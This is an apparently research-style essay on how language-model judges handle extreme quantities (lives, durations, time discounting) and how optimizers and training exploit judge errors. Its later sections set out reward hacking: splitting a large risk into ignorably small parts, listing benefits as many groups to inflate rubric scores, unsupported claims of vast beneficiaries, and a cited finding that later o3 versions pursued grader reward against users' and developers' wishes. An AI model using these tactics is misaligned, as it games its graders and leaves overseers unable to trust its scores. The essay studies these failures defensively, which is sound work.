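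How a model would weigh a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people is unknown. That chance is about 1,900 times smaller than the chance of winning the rarest prize in the 20-toss game, and none of these gambles had lives as prizes. The kidney-disease decisions concerned patients' health, but each was about whether to test one person. A model's behavior with money might not carry over to lives, since it could calculate an expected payout in dollars and still refuse to treat lives that way.

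Researchers could test this with the chain of trades, using lives instead of years. They would ask the model about each pair of neighboring tickets in a separate conversation, then ask it to compare the first ticket with the last. Payoffs that grew tenfold with each trade would exceed any realistic population, so they would have to grow more slowly. If each trade halved the chance and quadrupled the number of lives, thirty trades would turn a certainty of saving one person into a slightly less than one-in-a-billion chance of saving about 10^18. A model that accepted every trade but preferred the first ticket to the last would have cyclic preferences, even if each answer seemed reasonable.

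## Very long durations and distant futures

A question about a million years could be about any of three situations. If one person suffers for a million years, the answer depends on how value grows with the length of an experience or a life. If a benefit arrives only after a million years, the answer depends on how much delay reduces its value. If humanity survives another million years, the number of people who would live in that time matters most, at least if value adds up across people.

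A judge can treat how long something lasts differently from how far in the future it happens. For example, someone might think that a pain lasting twice as long is twice as bad and still care little about pain in the year 3000.

### How long an experience lasts

Duration neglect is the tendency to judge a past experience with little regard for how long it lasted. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues explained it with the peak-end rule. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) describes this rule as predicting how much pain or pleasure people remember from the average of the experience's most intense moment and its final part.

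In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the shorter trial and more but ended less badly.

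The peak-end rule describes how people remember pain they have felt. A judge who applied it strictly would have a magnitude exponent of zero for duration, and would rate a million years of steady pain as no worse than a minute of it. A language model asked about a million years of pain can draw only on the number and on what it learned from people's accounts of their experiences. It is unknown whether models have learned duration neglect from those accounts.

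People do respond to the length of a life when they can compare written descriptions of two lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described the person's work, family, income and death. The researchers randomly varied the age at death between 60 and 90, and longer lives were significantly more popular.

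GPT-5.4's choices responded even more strongly to length of life, 1.84 times as strongly as people's when the model answered immediately and 2.02 times as strongly when it reasoned first. After allowing for how strongly each responded to income, the model valued longer life about 45% more than people did when it answered immediately, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 127% more when it reasoned first. The researchers wanted to learn about human preferences, so these choices may reflect GPT-5.4's predictions of what people would choose rather than its own values.

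The study provides little evidence about very long lives, because the longest life was only 1.5 times the shortest. Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that value grows with the logarithm of age at death, which is hard to distinguish from proportional growth between 60 and 90. Living to 75 instead of 60 gives 55% of the benefit of living to 90 if growth is logarithmic, and 50% if it is proportional. But living for a million years instead of 75 would be worth about 23 times as much as living to 90 instead of 60 if growth is logarithmic, and about 33,000 times as much if it is proportional.

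### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

A discount function D(t) is the weight a judge gives to a benefit that arrives after a delay of t. In the standard model, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) sets out, the judge multiplies the value of each benefit by its weight and adds the results. Two discount functions are especially common:

- Exponential: D(t) = e^(−rt). The discount rate, r, never changes, so each year of delay removes the same share of the remaining value.
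- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). The discount rate at time t is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and falls as the delay grows.

A judge who discounts hyperbolically can reverse their preference between two payments when both are moved further into the future, because the discount rate falls with delay. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives an example in which the later payment is 20% larger. Suppose k is 0.25 a year. The judge prefers $100 now to $120 in a year, since the $120 is worth $96 to them today. But they prefer $120 in eleven years to $100 in ten, because those sums are worth $32 and $29 to them today. A judge who discounts exponentially would make the same choice in both cases.

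### Money now or money later

Early chat models strongly favored sooner rewards over larger, later ones. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found that GPT-3.5's choices between sooner and later rewards did not depend on how much larger the later reward was. GPT-4's choices did depend on the size of the reward, but it favored sooner rewards more than people do, even when it explained its reasoning.

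Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum of up to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now, and divided $1,000 by it to get the weight the model gave to money at that delay. A later sum of $1,500, for example, gives a weight of 0.67. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and exponential curves fitted larger models worse. This comparison excludes models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

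The researchers conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value. A hyperbolic discount curve alone does not show this, because the weight also depends on the discount rate k. At five years, a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 a year gives a weight of 0.17, while an exponential curve with r = 0.05 gives 0.78. The hyperbolic curve gives more weight than the exponential one only after about 90 years, far beyond the delays tested.

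Newer models look patient on a standard questionnaire with 27 choices, such as $80 today or $85 in 157 days. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) explains how researchers use the answers to estimate k. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave the questionnaire to several models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) and compared the results with an earlier estimate for people. The last column below applies each k to the choice between $80 and $85.

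| Respondents | k per day | Sum in 157 days worth $80 today |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $111 |
| People | 0.013 | $243 |

But a closer test suggested that the small Qwen models were less patient than they had seemed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted the later sum to find where Qwen3-4B switched between it and the immediate one, and the median discount rate k was 0.018, higher than the figure for people. When the model reasoned before answering, it had no switching point on 17 of the 27 questions, even though the later sum rose to 20 times the immediate one; for example, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week.

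The researchers also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, often with a stated time horizon. When the horizon was one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, and Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose it. Some of these models were less consistent when both sums could arrive in time. At a horizon of 50 years, swapping the order of the options changed GPT-5.4's answer in 27% of cases. With no stated horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always chose the larger sum when it was listed second, but only about 20% of the time when it was listed first.

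A model's preference between sooner and later rewards is also easy to change. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when prompts encouraged them to think about the future. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that separated long-term answers from short-term ones. They then pushed the activations along that direction while the model advised a user who could take one sum now or another later.

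The delays ranged from an hour to ten years. Without any push, the model was indifferent on average between an immediate sum and a later one 2.67 times as large. A strong push toward the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and an equally strong push toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. For a ten-year delay, the model required more than 56 times as much money to wait after the short-term push as after the long-term one. Pushes in random directions had smaller and less consistent effects.

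None of these choices directly measures how a model values wellbeing at different times. Someone who can earn 5% a year on savings should ask for at least $1,276 in five years instead of $1,000 now, even if they care equally about every year of their life.

### From five years to a million

Suppose one judge discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1 a year, and another discounts exponentially with r = 0.0811. Their weights never differ by more than 0.02 in the first five years, but they soon separate:

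| Delay | Hyperbolic weight | Exponential weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 years | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 years | 0.01 | 6 × 10^−36 |
| One million years | 0.00001 | Less than 10^−35,000 |

If both judges value lives in proportion to their number, the hyperbolic judge gives a trillion people a million years from now as much weight as ten million people today, while the exponential judge gives those future people essentially none.

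The judges also disagree about benefits that last. If a benefit is worth 1 a year forever, the exponential judge values it at

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r,

which is about 12.3. The hyperbolic judge values the first T years of it at

∫₀^T 1/(1 + kt) dt = ln(1 + kT)/k.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the total value of a constant benefit is about 4 for the first five years, 46 for the first thousand and 115 for the first million. The total grows roughly with the logarithm of the duration, so it has no limit, but each further tenfold increase in duration adds only about 23. Exponential discounting puts a ceiling on the total, however long the benefit lasts.

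We can't tell from a hyperbolic curve fitted to a model's choices over 60 months which kind of judge the model would be over longer periods. Suppose we multiply the hyperbolic weight by e^(−0.001t). At five years, this lowers the weight by half a percent, too little for these experiments to detect. But the permanent benefit now has a finite value of about 41, and the weight at a million years is below 10^−400.

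Researchers could ask about much longer delays, but they would have to ask about lives instead of money, since nobody can promise a payment due a million years from now.

### Should future wellbeing count for less?

The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments relative to earlier ones was "ethically indefensible". Derek Parfit later compared distance in time with distance in space. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the injury matters just as much whether it happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, however, one death today counts as much as a billion deaths in about 425 years.

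A lower discount rate only postpones the problem. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) reports the objection that exponential discounting gives future generations too little weight even when each period counts almost as much as the one before. If each year has 99.9% of the previous year's weight, the years after the first 10,000 together have less than 0.005% of the total.

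These objections apply to discounting wellbeing, but there are better reasons to discount money. Money can earn a return, and an extra dollar may matter less to future people if they are richer than we are. *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (2025) explains that regulators have traditionally discounted benefits by 3 to 7% a year to reflect what industry could otherwise have earned on the money. Over a century, the choice of rate can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile. Preventing $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now is worth $52 billion today at 3%, but only about $1.2 billion at 7%.

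Climate economists have argued about the discount rate for decades. Nicholas Stern used a relatively low rate and recommended cutting emissions quickly, while William Nordhaus used a relatively high one and recommended cutting them slowly. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) treats the rate as a moral judgment about fairness between generations, which researchers usually make without asking the public. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes the debate as unresolved and discusses picking the policy that minimizes the largest possible regret across the rates in the literature, which doesn't require settling on one rate.

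The risk of extinction is a reason to give future wellbeing less weight. If humanity faces a constant extinction rate h, the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy a benefit at time t is e^(−ht). Weighting the benefit by this chance has the same form as exponential discounting, but the benefit counts in full, however distant, if people survive to receive it.

If we are unsure of h, the effective discount rate falls over time, because the longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along. Suppose our uncertainty about h follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of survival is then

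∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh = 1/(1 + kt),

which is exactly the hyperbolic function. A judge with hyperbolic weights could therefore care equally about people at all times and just be unsure how long humanity will last.

Some economists discount future benefits because any benefit that lasts forever would otherwise have an infinite total, which seems to make it impossible to say that one such future is better than another. Ord (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the problem lies in ordinary arithmetic, and instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. In this system, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number, ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. A future with two units of benefit in every period is therefore twice as good as a future with one, and no discounting is needed to compare them.

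### How many people the future could contain

If future wellbeing counts as much as present wellbeing, the number of future lives can outweigh every other consideration. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, there could be 10^16 future lives of ordinary length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much, in expectation, as saving 100 million people. One objection is that such tiny chances should not decide what we do. Several others concern the future lives themselves.

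The philosopher David Thorstad replies that surviving one danger is worth much less if other dangers remain. For example, if the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another thousand years. With a billion people alive at a time, that is 10^10 lives, a million times fewer than Bostrom's figure. But this reply depends on confidence that the risk will stay high. If there is even a 1% chance that the risk soon falls to almost nothing and humanity lasts a billion years, the expected number of lives rises to about 10^14.

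Other critics think we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die but not for those who are never born. It is then hard to explain why we should avoid creating people who would be miserable, since they do not exist yet either.

*Eigenism* (2026) instead bases our duties to future people on how much of ourselves continues in them. Our children's and grandchildren's world will still carry much of our "pattern", so we have a strong duty to look after it. We are less connected to people in the deep future, and their numbers do not oblige us to sacrifice those alive today. The theory does not discount for time itself, but connectedness acts as a discount function, so its conclusions about a trillion distant people depend on how quickly connectedness declines. It also seems to imply that we owe less to people alive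 now whose lives have little in common with ours, which many people would find hard to accept.

### Shifting a model's position with stories

A modest amount of training can change which side of this dispute a model favors. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories in which one character defends a moral position to another. Some characters argued for safeguarding future generations, and others for helping people alive today. The stories also linked each advocate to a university through details irrelevant to the argument, such as a sweatshirt or a cup.

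The researchers then asked 16 open-ended questions about moral priorities and 24 questions that offered a choice between two fictional charities.

| Training stories | Open-ended answers that favored the future | Choices of the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite universities linked to the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
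| Elite universities linked to the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Training GPT-4.1 on stories that linked the future-focused position to universities such as Yale doubled the share of its open-ended answers that favored the future. The model's choices between charities were even less stable. Training on stories that gave neither side the more prestigious universities raised the share of future-focused choices from about one in six to more than two in three. When the elite characters in the stories favored the present, the model gave fewer future-focused open-ended answers than the original GPT-4.1 but chose the future-focused charity much more often.

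Both measures record which cause a model favors, but not how much less weight, if any, the model would give to people a million years from now than to people in the next century.

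## How an optimizer could exploit errors at extreme scale

An optimizer could be a program that generates a million plans and keeps the one a model judge scores highest, or a training run that makes a model more likely to write whatever its grader rewards. In both cases, errors that rarely matter in a single judgment matter much more, because the optimizer favors outputs that the judge or grader overrates.

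Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if we pick the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 options it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with a billion it would be about 6. The disappointment shrinks if one option is much better than the others. In corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), it falls to 0.54 when the three true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

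A search can also reach magnitudes at which nobody has checked the judge. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this failure extremal Goodhart. The judge may have learned a simple rule that works only in the range it was learned from, or the true relationship may change outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so damage estimates based on its readings would be too low for the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that this kind of failure often comes with little or no warning.

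### When a distorted scale does no harm

Suppose plans differ only in how many lives they save, no risk is involved, and every plan describes its effects in the same way. Any value function that rises with the number of lives then gives the highest score to the plan that saves the most. With a magnitude exponent of 0.03, saving a billion people scores 1.86 and saving a trillion scores 2.29. A judge that scored plans in proportion to lives saved would rate the second 1,000 times higher than the first, but would make the same choice. Compressed ratings alone therefore do not show that optimizing against a judge would go badly.

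This requires exact scores. If a judge rounds to whole points on a 100-point scale, the bounded function from the first section's table gives 100 to both a billion and a trillion, so the search does not favor the trillion.

Random errors also make the search more likely to pick the wrong plan when the scale is compressed. Suppose a thousand plans would each save a billion people and one would save ten billion. A judge scores each plan by the natural logarithm of the number of lives saved, with random errors whose standard deviation is 1. The best plan's average score is only 2.3 higher than the others', and the search picks it about 19% of the time. If the judge scored plans in proportion to lives saved, with a standard deviation of a billion lives, the search would almost always pick the best plan.

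### Dividing a budget

A distorted value function can also cause bad choices without any random error if a plan has to trade one good against another. Suppose a planner spends x₁ on one program and x₂ on another, and saving a life costs c₁ in the first and c₂ in the second. A logarithmic judge scores the result as

a₁ ln(x₁/c₁) + a₂ ln(x₂/c₂).

Since ln(x/c) = ln x − ln c, the costs only subtract a fixed amount from the score. The highest-scoring plan gives the first program a₁/(a₁ + a₂) of the budget, however many lives each dollar saves.

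For example, suppose the slopes are equal, the budget is $1 billion, and saving a life costs $1,000 in the first program and $1 million in the second. The plan the judge rates highest gives each program half the money and saves 500,500 people. Spending everything on the first program would save 1 million.

An optimizer could make this worse by dividing up the programs differently. If it presented the expensive program as nine regional ones, each with the same slope as the cheap program, the cheap program would get only a tenth of the budget and the plan would save 100,900 people.

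A power function takes some account of cost. The cheap program in the original example gets 85% of the money with an exponent of 0.2 and 55% with an exponent of 0.03. Some people would want to fund both programs out of fairness, but few would say the split should be the same whether a life costs $1,000 or $1 million.

### Large harms and small risks

A judge with a low upper limit on how bad it can rate a harm will rate a quadrillion deaths as only slightly worse than a billion, so a small benefit can decide between them. Suppose the badness of N deaths and the value of saving N people are both N/(N + 1,000,000). Going from a billion deaths to a quadrillion then adds about 0.0010 to the badness, while saving 1,100 people has a value of about 0.0011. The judge therefore rates a plan that kills a quadrillion people and saves 1,100 higher than one that kills a billion and saves nobody.

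An optimizer searching among plans with at least a billion victims would mostly ignore the number of victims and look for small benefits. A strict believer in such a low ceiling might accept this, but a judge could make the same choice only because its rating scale ends at 100. An unbounded function can be just as bad if it is flat enough. With an exponent of 0.03, saving one person counts for more than the difference between a billion deaths and a quadrillion.

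A judge that ignores small chances has a similar weakness. Suppose it disregards any chance below one in 100,000. An optimizer proposes a step that saves a dollar but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people, and the judge approves it. If the optimizer proposes a million such steps, each with an independent risk, the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The judge has to evaluate this whole series in advance. It would probably reject the series if it were given all the steps as one plan. Keeping a running total of past risks is not quite the right fix, because a risk that everyone has already survived no longer threatens anyone.

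The optimizer may not need many steps, because it could split a single large risk into scenarios that are each too unlikely to count. For example, it could treat each day on which a machine might fail as a separate scenario.

### Claims of enormous benefits

A proportional judge avoids the budget mistake and keeps counting victims beyond a billion, but an unsupported claim can dominate its scores. Suppose a plan includes the claim that it will benefit 10^50 people, and the judge assigns that claim a probability of one in 10^30. The expected number of beneficiaries is still 10^20, more than ten billion times the current human population.

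This is Pascal's mugging, except that nobody has to intend the deception. If one plan in a billion contains such a claim, a search through several billion plans will probably find one. The claim would have little effect if the judge gave it a small enough probability, but the judge would have to distinguish between extraordinarily small numbers to do that. A judge that never assigns a probability below one in a million would still value the claim at 10^44 people.

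A judge that scores outcomes by the logarithm of their size is much harder to exploit with tiny chances of enormous numbers. The logarithm of 10^50 is only about five times the logarithm of the world's population, and a one-in-a-million chance of it adds about 0.0001 to the score. Making a judge more sensitive to scope can therefore correct its neglect of large numbers but also make it easier to exploit.

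Model judges sometimes give credit for claims they should not accept. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on answers with and without explanations. Judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not support the answer. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones.

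Training can encourage such claims. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to earn points by stating that its answers were correct. The responses scored 0.83 under the original grading instructions and 0.42 under instructions not to give credit for those statements alone. The new instructions also required the judge to quote supporting text, though most of the drop came before the researchers checked the quotations. The experiment did not involve claims about numbers of people, but a judge that demanded evidence would presumably be harder to fool with those too.

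### Describing a total as a whole or in parts

A compressed judge can give very different scores to the same outcome if it scores each part separately and adds the results. The table compares one group of a trillion people with a thousand groups of a billion. In the bounded row, the ceiling is 1 and K is one million.

| Value function | Score as one group | Score as a thousand groups | Increase |
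|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10^12 | 10^12 | None |
| Power, ρ = 0.95 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^11 | 1.4 times |
| Power, ρ = 0.2 | 251 | 63,096 | 251 times |
| Power, ρ = 0.03 | 2.3 | 1,862 | 813 times |
| Logarithmic | 27.6 | 20,723 | 750 times |
| Bounded | 1 | 999 | 999 times |

For a power function with exponent ρ, splitting a total into m equal parts multiplies the score by m^(1−ρ). Listing every person separately makes the score proportional to the number of people, whatever the value of ρ.

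An optimizer would do best to list benefits in parts and state harms as a single total. Suppose a plan saves a million people and kills a trillion, and the judge scores each listed group by raising its size to the power of 0.2. If the plan lists the people saved as a thousand villages of a thousand, they add 3,981 points, while the trillion deaths subtract only 251. The judge therefore approves the plan, even though it kills a million people for each one it saves.

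Some graders already add up points in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics with weighted criteria. A model marks each criterion as met or not, and the score depends on the total weight of the criteria met. If a rubric had a criterion for each village but only one for all deaths, the number of criteria could affect the score more than the number of people. A judge that gives one overall rating might avoid this, or might still rate a long list of benefits more highly.

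### When a penalty for unusual behavior fails

Developers often limit optimization by penalizing a model for straying from its original behavior. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x)/Q(x) ),

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of writing x and P(x) is the trained model's. Training then maximizes the average score minus a multiple of D.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true value plus error. Whether the penalty works depends heavily on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

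Suppose a model gains 10 points in average score by occasionally writing something that the judge greatly overrates. If the judge overrates it by t points, the model needs to write it only 10/t of the time. The penalty depends on how often the original model wrote things that the judge overrated by that much.

| Error, t | How often the trained model writes it | KL divergence if errors of t or more had probability 1/t³ | KL divergence if they had probability e^(−t) |
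|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

When errors have the heavy tail in the third column, the model can get the same increase in score with almost no penalty by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some models have arbitrarily high scores and almost no KL divergence from the original model, but no more true value. Training will not necessarily find these models.

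Weakening the penalty makes true value grow without bound if true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to it. Both conditions on the errors matter. If light-tailed errors average zero but occur only in mediocre plans, selecting for very high scores can lead back to those plans.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (models trained to score answers) and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They could not search all possible text, and the scores were for general quality rather than numbers of people. A judge that takes claimed numbers at face value could easily have heavy-tailed errors, since 10^50 takes hardly any more text to write than 10^5. If the chance of a claim above N falls as N^(−s), the number claimed is heavy-tailed, but its logarithm is not:

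P(ln N > x) = e^(−sx).

A logarithmic judge therefore makes the penalty more effective against enormous claims, while remaining likely to divide a budget badly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later showed, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that whether too much optimization is merely useless or actively harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow errors to depend on true value and construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur in the least valuable options. In one version, raising the required score tenfold cuts the expected true value of the selected option by a factor of about 100. The same pattern could arise among plans with exaggerated numbers if people make the boldest claims for their weakest plans.

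Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small model on scores raised to powers of up to 10, keeping their signs. This preserved the ranking of answers but made the extreme scores much more extreme. With a KL penalty, ratings from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed as training continued. A search that picks the top plan depends only on the ranking, but training that averages scores over random answers also depends on how large the scores are.

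A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making particular answers far more likely, largely prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues deliberately created most of the heavy tails, but they found a similar pattern when they used a model to attack a reward model with token strings that could be nonsense.

Even a good penalty only limits how far a model can exploit a judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty does not correct the judge's errors and that some recent large training runs have worked without one.

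### Training finds flaws in graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected the credit a model had newly received on individual criteria. With the weak grader, the rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

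Using a stronger grader did not make up for what the rubrics omitted. Strong judges rated the trained model's answers above the original model's when they used the rubrics, but below them when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which flaws training exploits first. Their judges sometimes accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as the correct answer to a math problem. For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers multiplied how often the starting model wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest product was exploited first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploited pattern in only six of those runs.

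The models hardly ever wrote these patterns on their own, so Lyu and colleagues first trained them to do so occasionally. Without this initial training, the models did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. In the main runs, they began to exploit only patterns that the judge would initially have rewarded at least about twice in every 256 responses. A judge that rewards unsupported claims of helping 10^50 people may therefore do little harm if the model almost never makes such claims.

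A single enormous claim could distort training. Lyu and colleagues used a method that compares eight answers to the same question and rescales their scores by how much they vary. If one answer had an astronomical score and the other seven had ordinary ones, the first would be rescaled to about 2.5 and each of the others to about −0.35. A claim of 10^50 beneficiaries would have no more influence than a claim of 10^20, but the differences among the seven ordinary answers would almost disappear.

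A model that thinks about its grader may find the grader's flaws by reasoning instead of by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions were more likely to do what they believed the grader would reward when it conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Such a model might work out that its grader ignores small risks, and then divide a large risk into parts small enough to be ignored.

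None of these experiments shows an optimizer exploiting errors about scale. Lyu and colleagues tested symbols, gibberish and stock phrases. The closest flaw in Mahmoud and colleagues' results was giving credit for a list with fewer items than the rubric required, which accounted for about 3% of the wrongly credited criteria. The failures with budgets, victims, risks and claims follow mathematically from the assumed value functions, but that doesn't establish whether training would find them in a real judge.

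### Comparing plans and doing arithmetic

One remedy is to have the judge compare plans side by side. Marks and Vollberg found that this made ratings nearly proportional to sums of up to £12. But it also changed how kimi-k2.5 weighed gains against losses. The model rated a £1 win more strongly than a £1 loss when it rated sums separately, but less strongly when it rated them together.

An optimizer that can add plans to the list being rated can manipulate the comparison. If plans are rated on a fixed scale in proportion to the lives they would save, one plan said to save a trillion people would push the ratings of realistic plans so close to zero that rounding could erase the differences between them. Comparing plans two at a time avoids this, but comparing every pair among a million plans would take about 500 billion comparisons. A knockout tournament needs far fewer, but it is reliable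 only if the judge's preferences are not cyclic (for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A).

Asking the judge the same question repeatedly may not help much either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that combining repeated verdicts adds little when their errors are correlated. If the correlation between errors is 0.8, averaging 100 verdicts reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 10%. If a judge compresses large numbers in the same way in every verdict, averaging would not remove that error.

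A more direct remedy is to use the judge only for quantities it can handle and explicit arithmetic for the rest. For example, the judge could rate how bad one death is compared with one lost limb, and a calculator could multiply by the numbers in each plan. This corrects the budget, counts every victim and gives the same total however a plan divides people into groups. It also combines a million small risks correctly if the plan lists them all.

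Multiplying unit values by numbers of people assumes that harms to different people add up. If the judge rates a headache as a billionth as bad as a death, the calculator scores a trillion headaches as equal to a thousand deaths. Defenders of limited aggregation reject this because they hold that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Multiplying by probabilities as well leads to fanaticism, where a tiny chance of a large enough benefit outweighs a certain, modest one.

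Even for someone who accepts those conclusions, the judge's small answers have to be very precise. If it values a headache at a billionth of a death when the right value is a trillionth, the calculated total is a thousand times too high. Arithmetic also offers no protection against false claims, since a false figure of 10^50 is multiplied in the same way as a true one.

### Checking answers across scales

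Researchers can also look for contradictions by asking for the exchange rate between two goods at a thousand units and again at a million, or by describing the same complete outcome as a whole and in parts. In the village example, the judge would no longer approve if the researchers described the people saved as one group of a million, because that group would add only 16 points.

When answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. But a judge with a bounded value function can consistently assign different exchange rates at different scales, so a check that requires a constant rate would reject a consistent moral view.

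The optimizer also selects for plans that pass the checks. Suppose a search generates a million plans, 1% of them exploit an error, and a check catches 99% of those. About 100 exploitative plans remain. If their scores are inflated enough, they will rank above every plan that doesn't exploit an error, and the search will choose one of them. To prevent this, the check would have to catch essentially every plan whose inflated score could rank it first.

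### Limiting extreme claims

A cap would stop a claim of 10^50 beneficiaries from dominating the scores. For instance, the judge could treat any number above a trillion as a trillion, but it would then score a trillion victims the same as a quadrillion. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about a stock-trading system with capped rewards, where the size of very large gains or losses would not affect the reward.

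The cap would also have to apply to a plan's total, because otherwise an optimizer could make a thousand separate claims, each just below the cap. If the cap applied only to benefits, the judge could still take huge harms seriously, but an optimizer could then defeat a rival plan by claiming, without support, that the rival plan would hurt 10^50 people.

Smith and Winkler recommend a more gradual correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The judge starts with a prior estimate of how good plans usually are and moves each new estimate part of the way toward it:

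corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here m is the average for plans of this kind, τ is how much their true values vary, and σ is the typical size of an error. With enormous numbers, it makes sense to count in powers of ten. Suppose plans typically help 10^3 people, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and claims are typically wrong by five powers of ten. The correction then reduces a claim of 10^50 people to about 10^4.8, or 64,000.

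The corrected number depends heavily on the assumed size of the errors. If claims are typically wrong by only one power of ten, it is about 10^26.5, which is still larger than the number for any realistic plan. The formula also assumes that errors are normally distributed, and nobody can check either assumption against a record of past claims about 10^50 people. For claims of ordinary size, developers could estimate the size and distribution of errors from completed plans.

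### Declining to judge

A judge could instead refuse to score any plan with numbers outside the range where researchers have tested the judge. This would prevent many of the mistakes described above, as long as the judge correctly identified out-of-range plans.

If a model's refusal to score a plan counts as zero, a plan that kills a trillion people scores better than one that kills a thousand, because only the smaller disaster gets a negative score. An optimizer would then be rewarded for making harmful plans larger. Rejecting the plan or sending it to people is safer, but people have no experience of such quantities either, and rejection could be an enormous mistake if the plan would have prevented a disaster on that scale.

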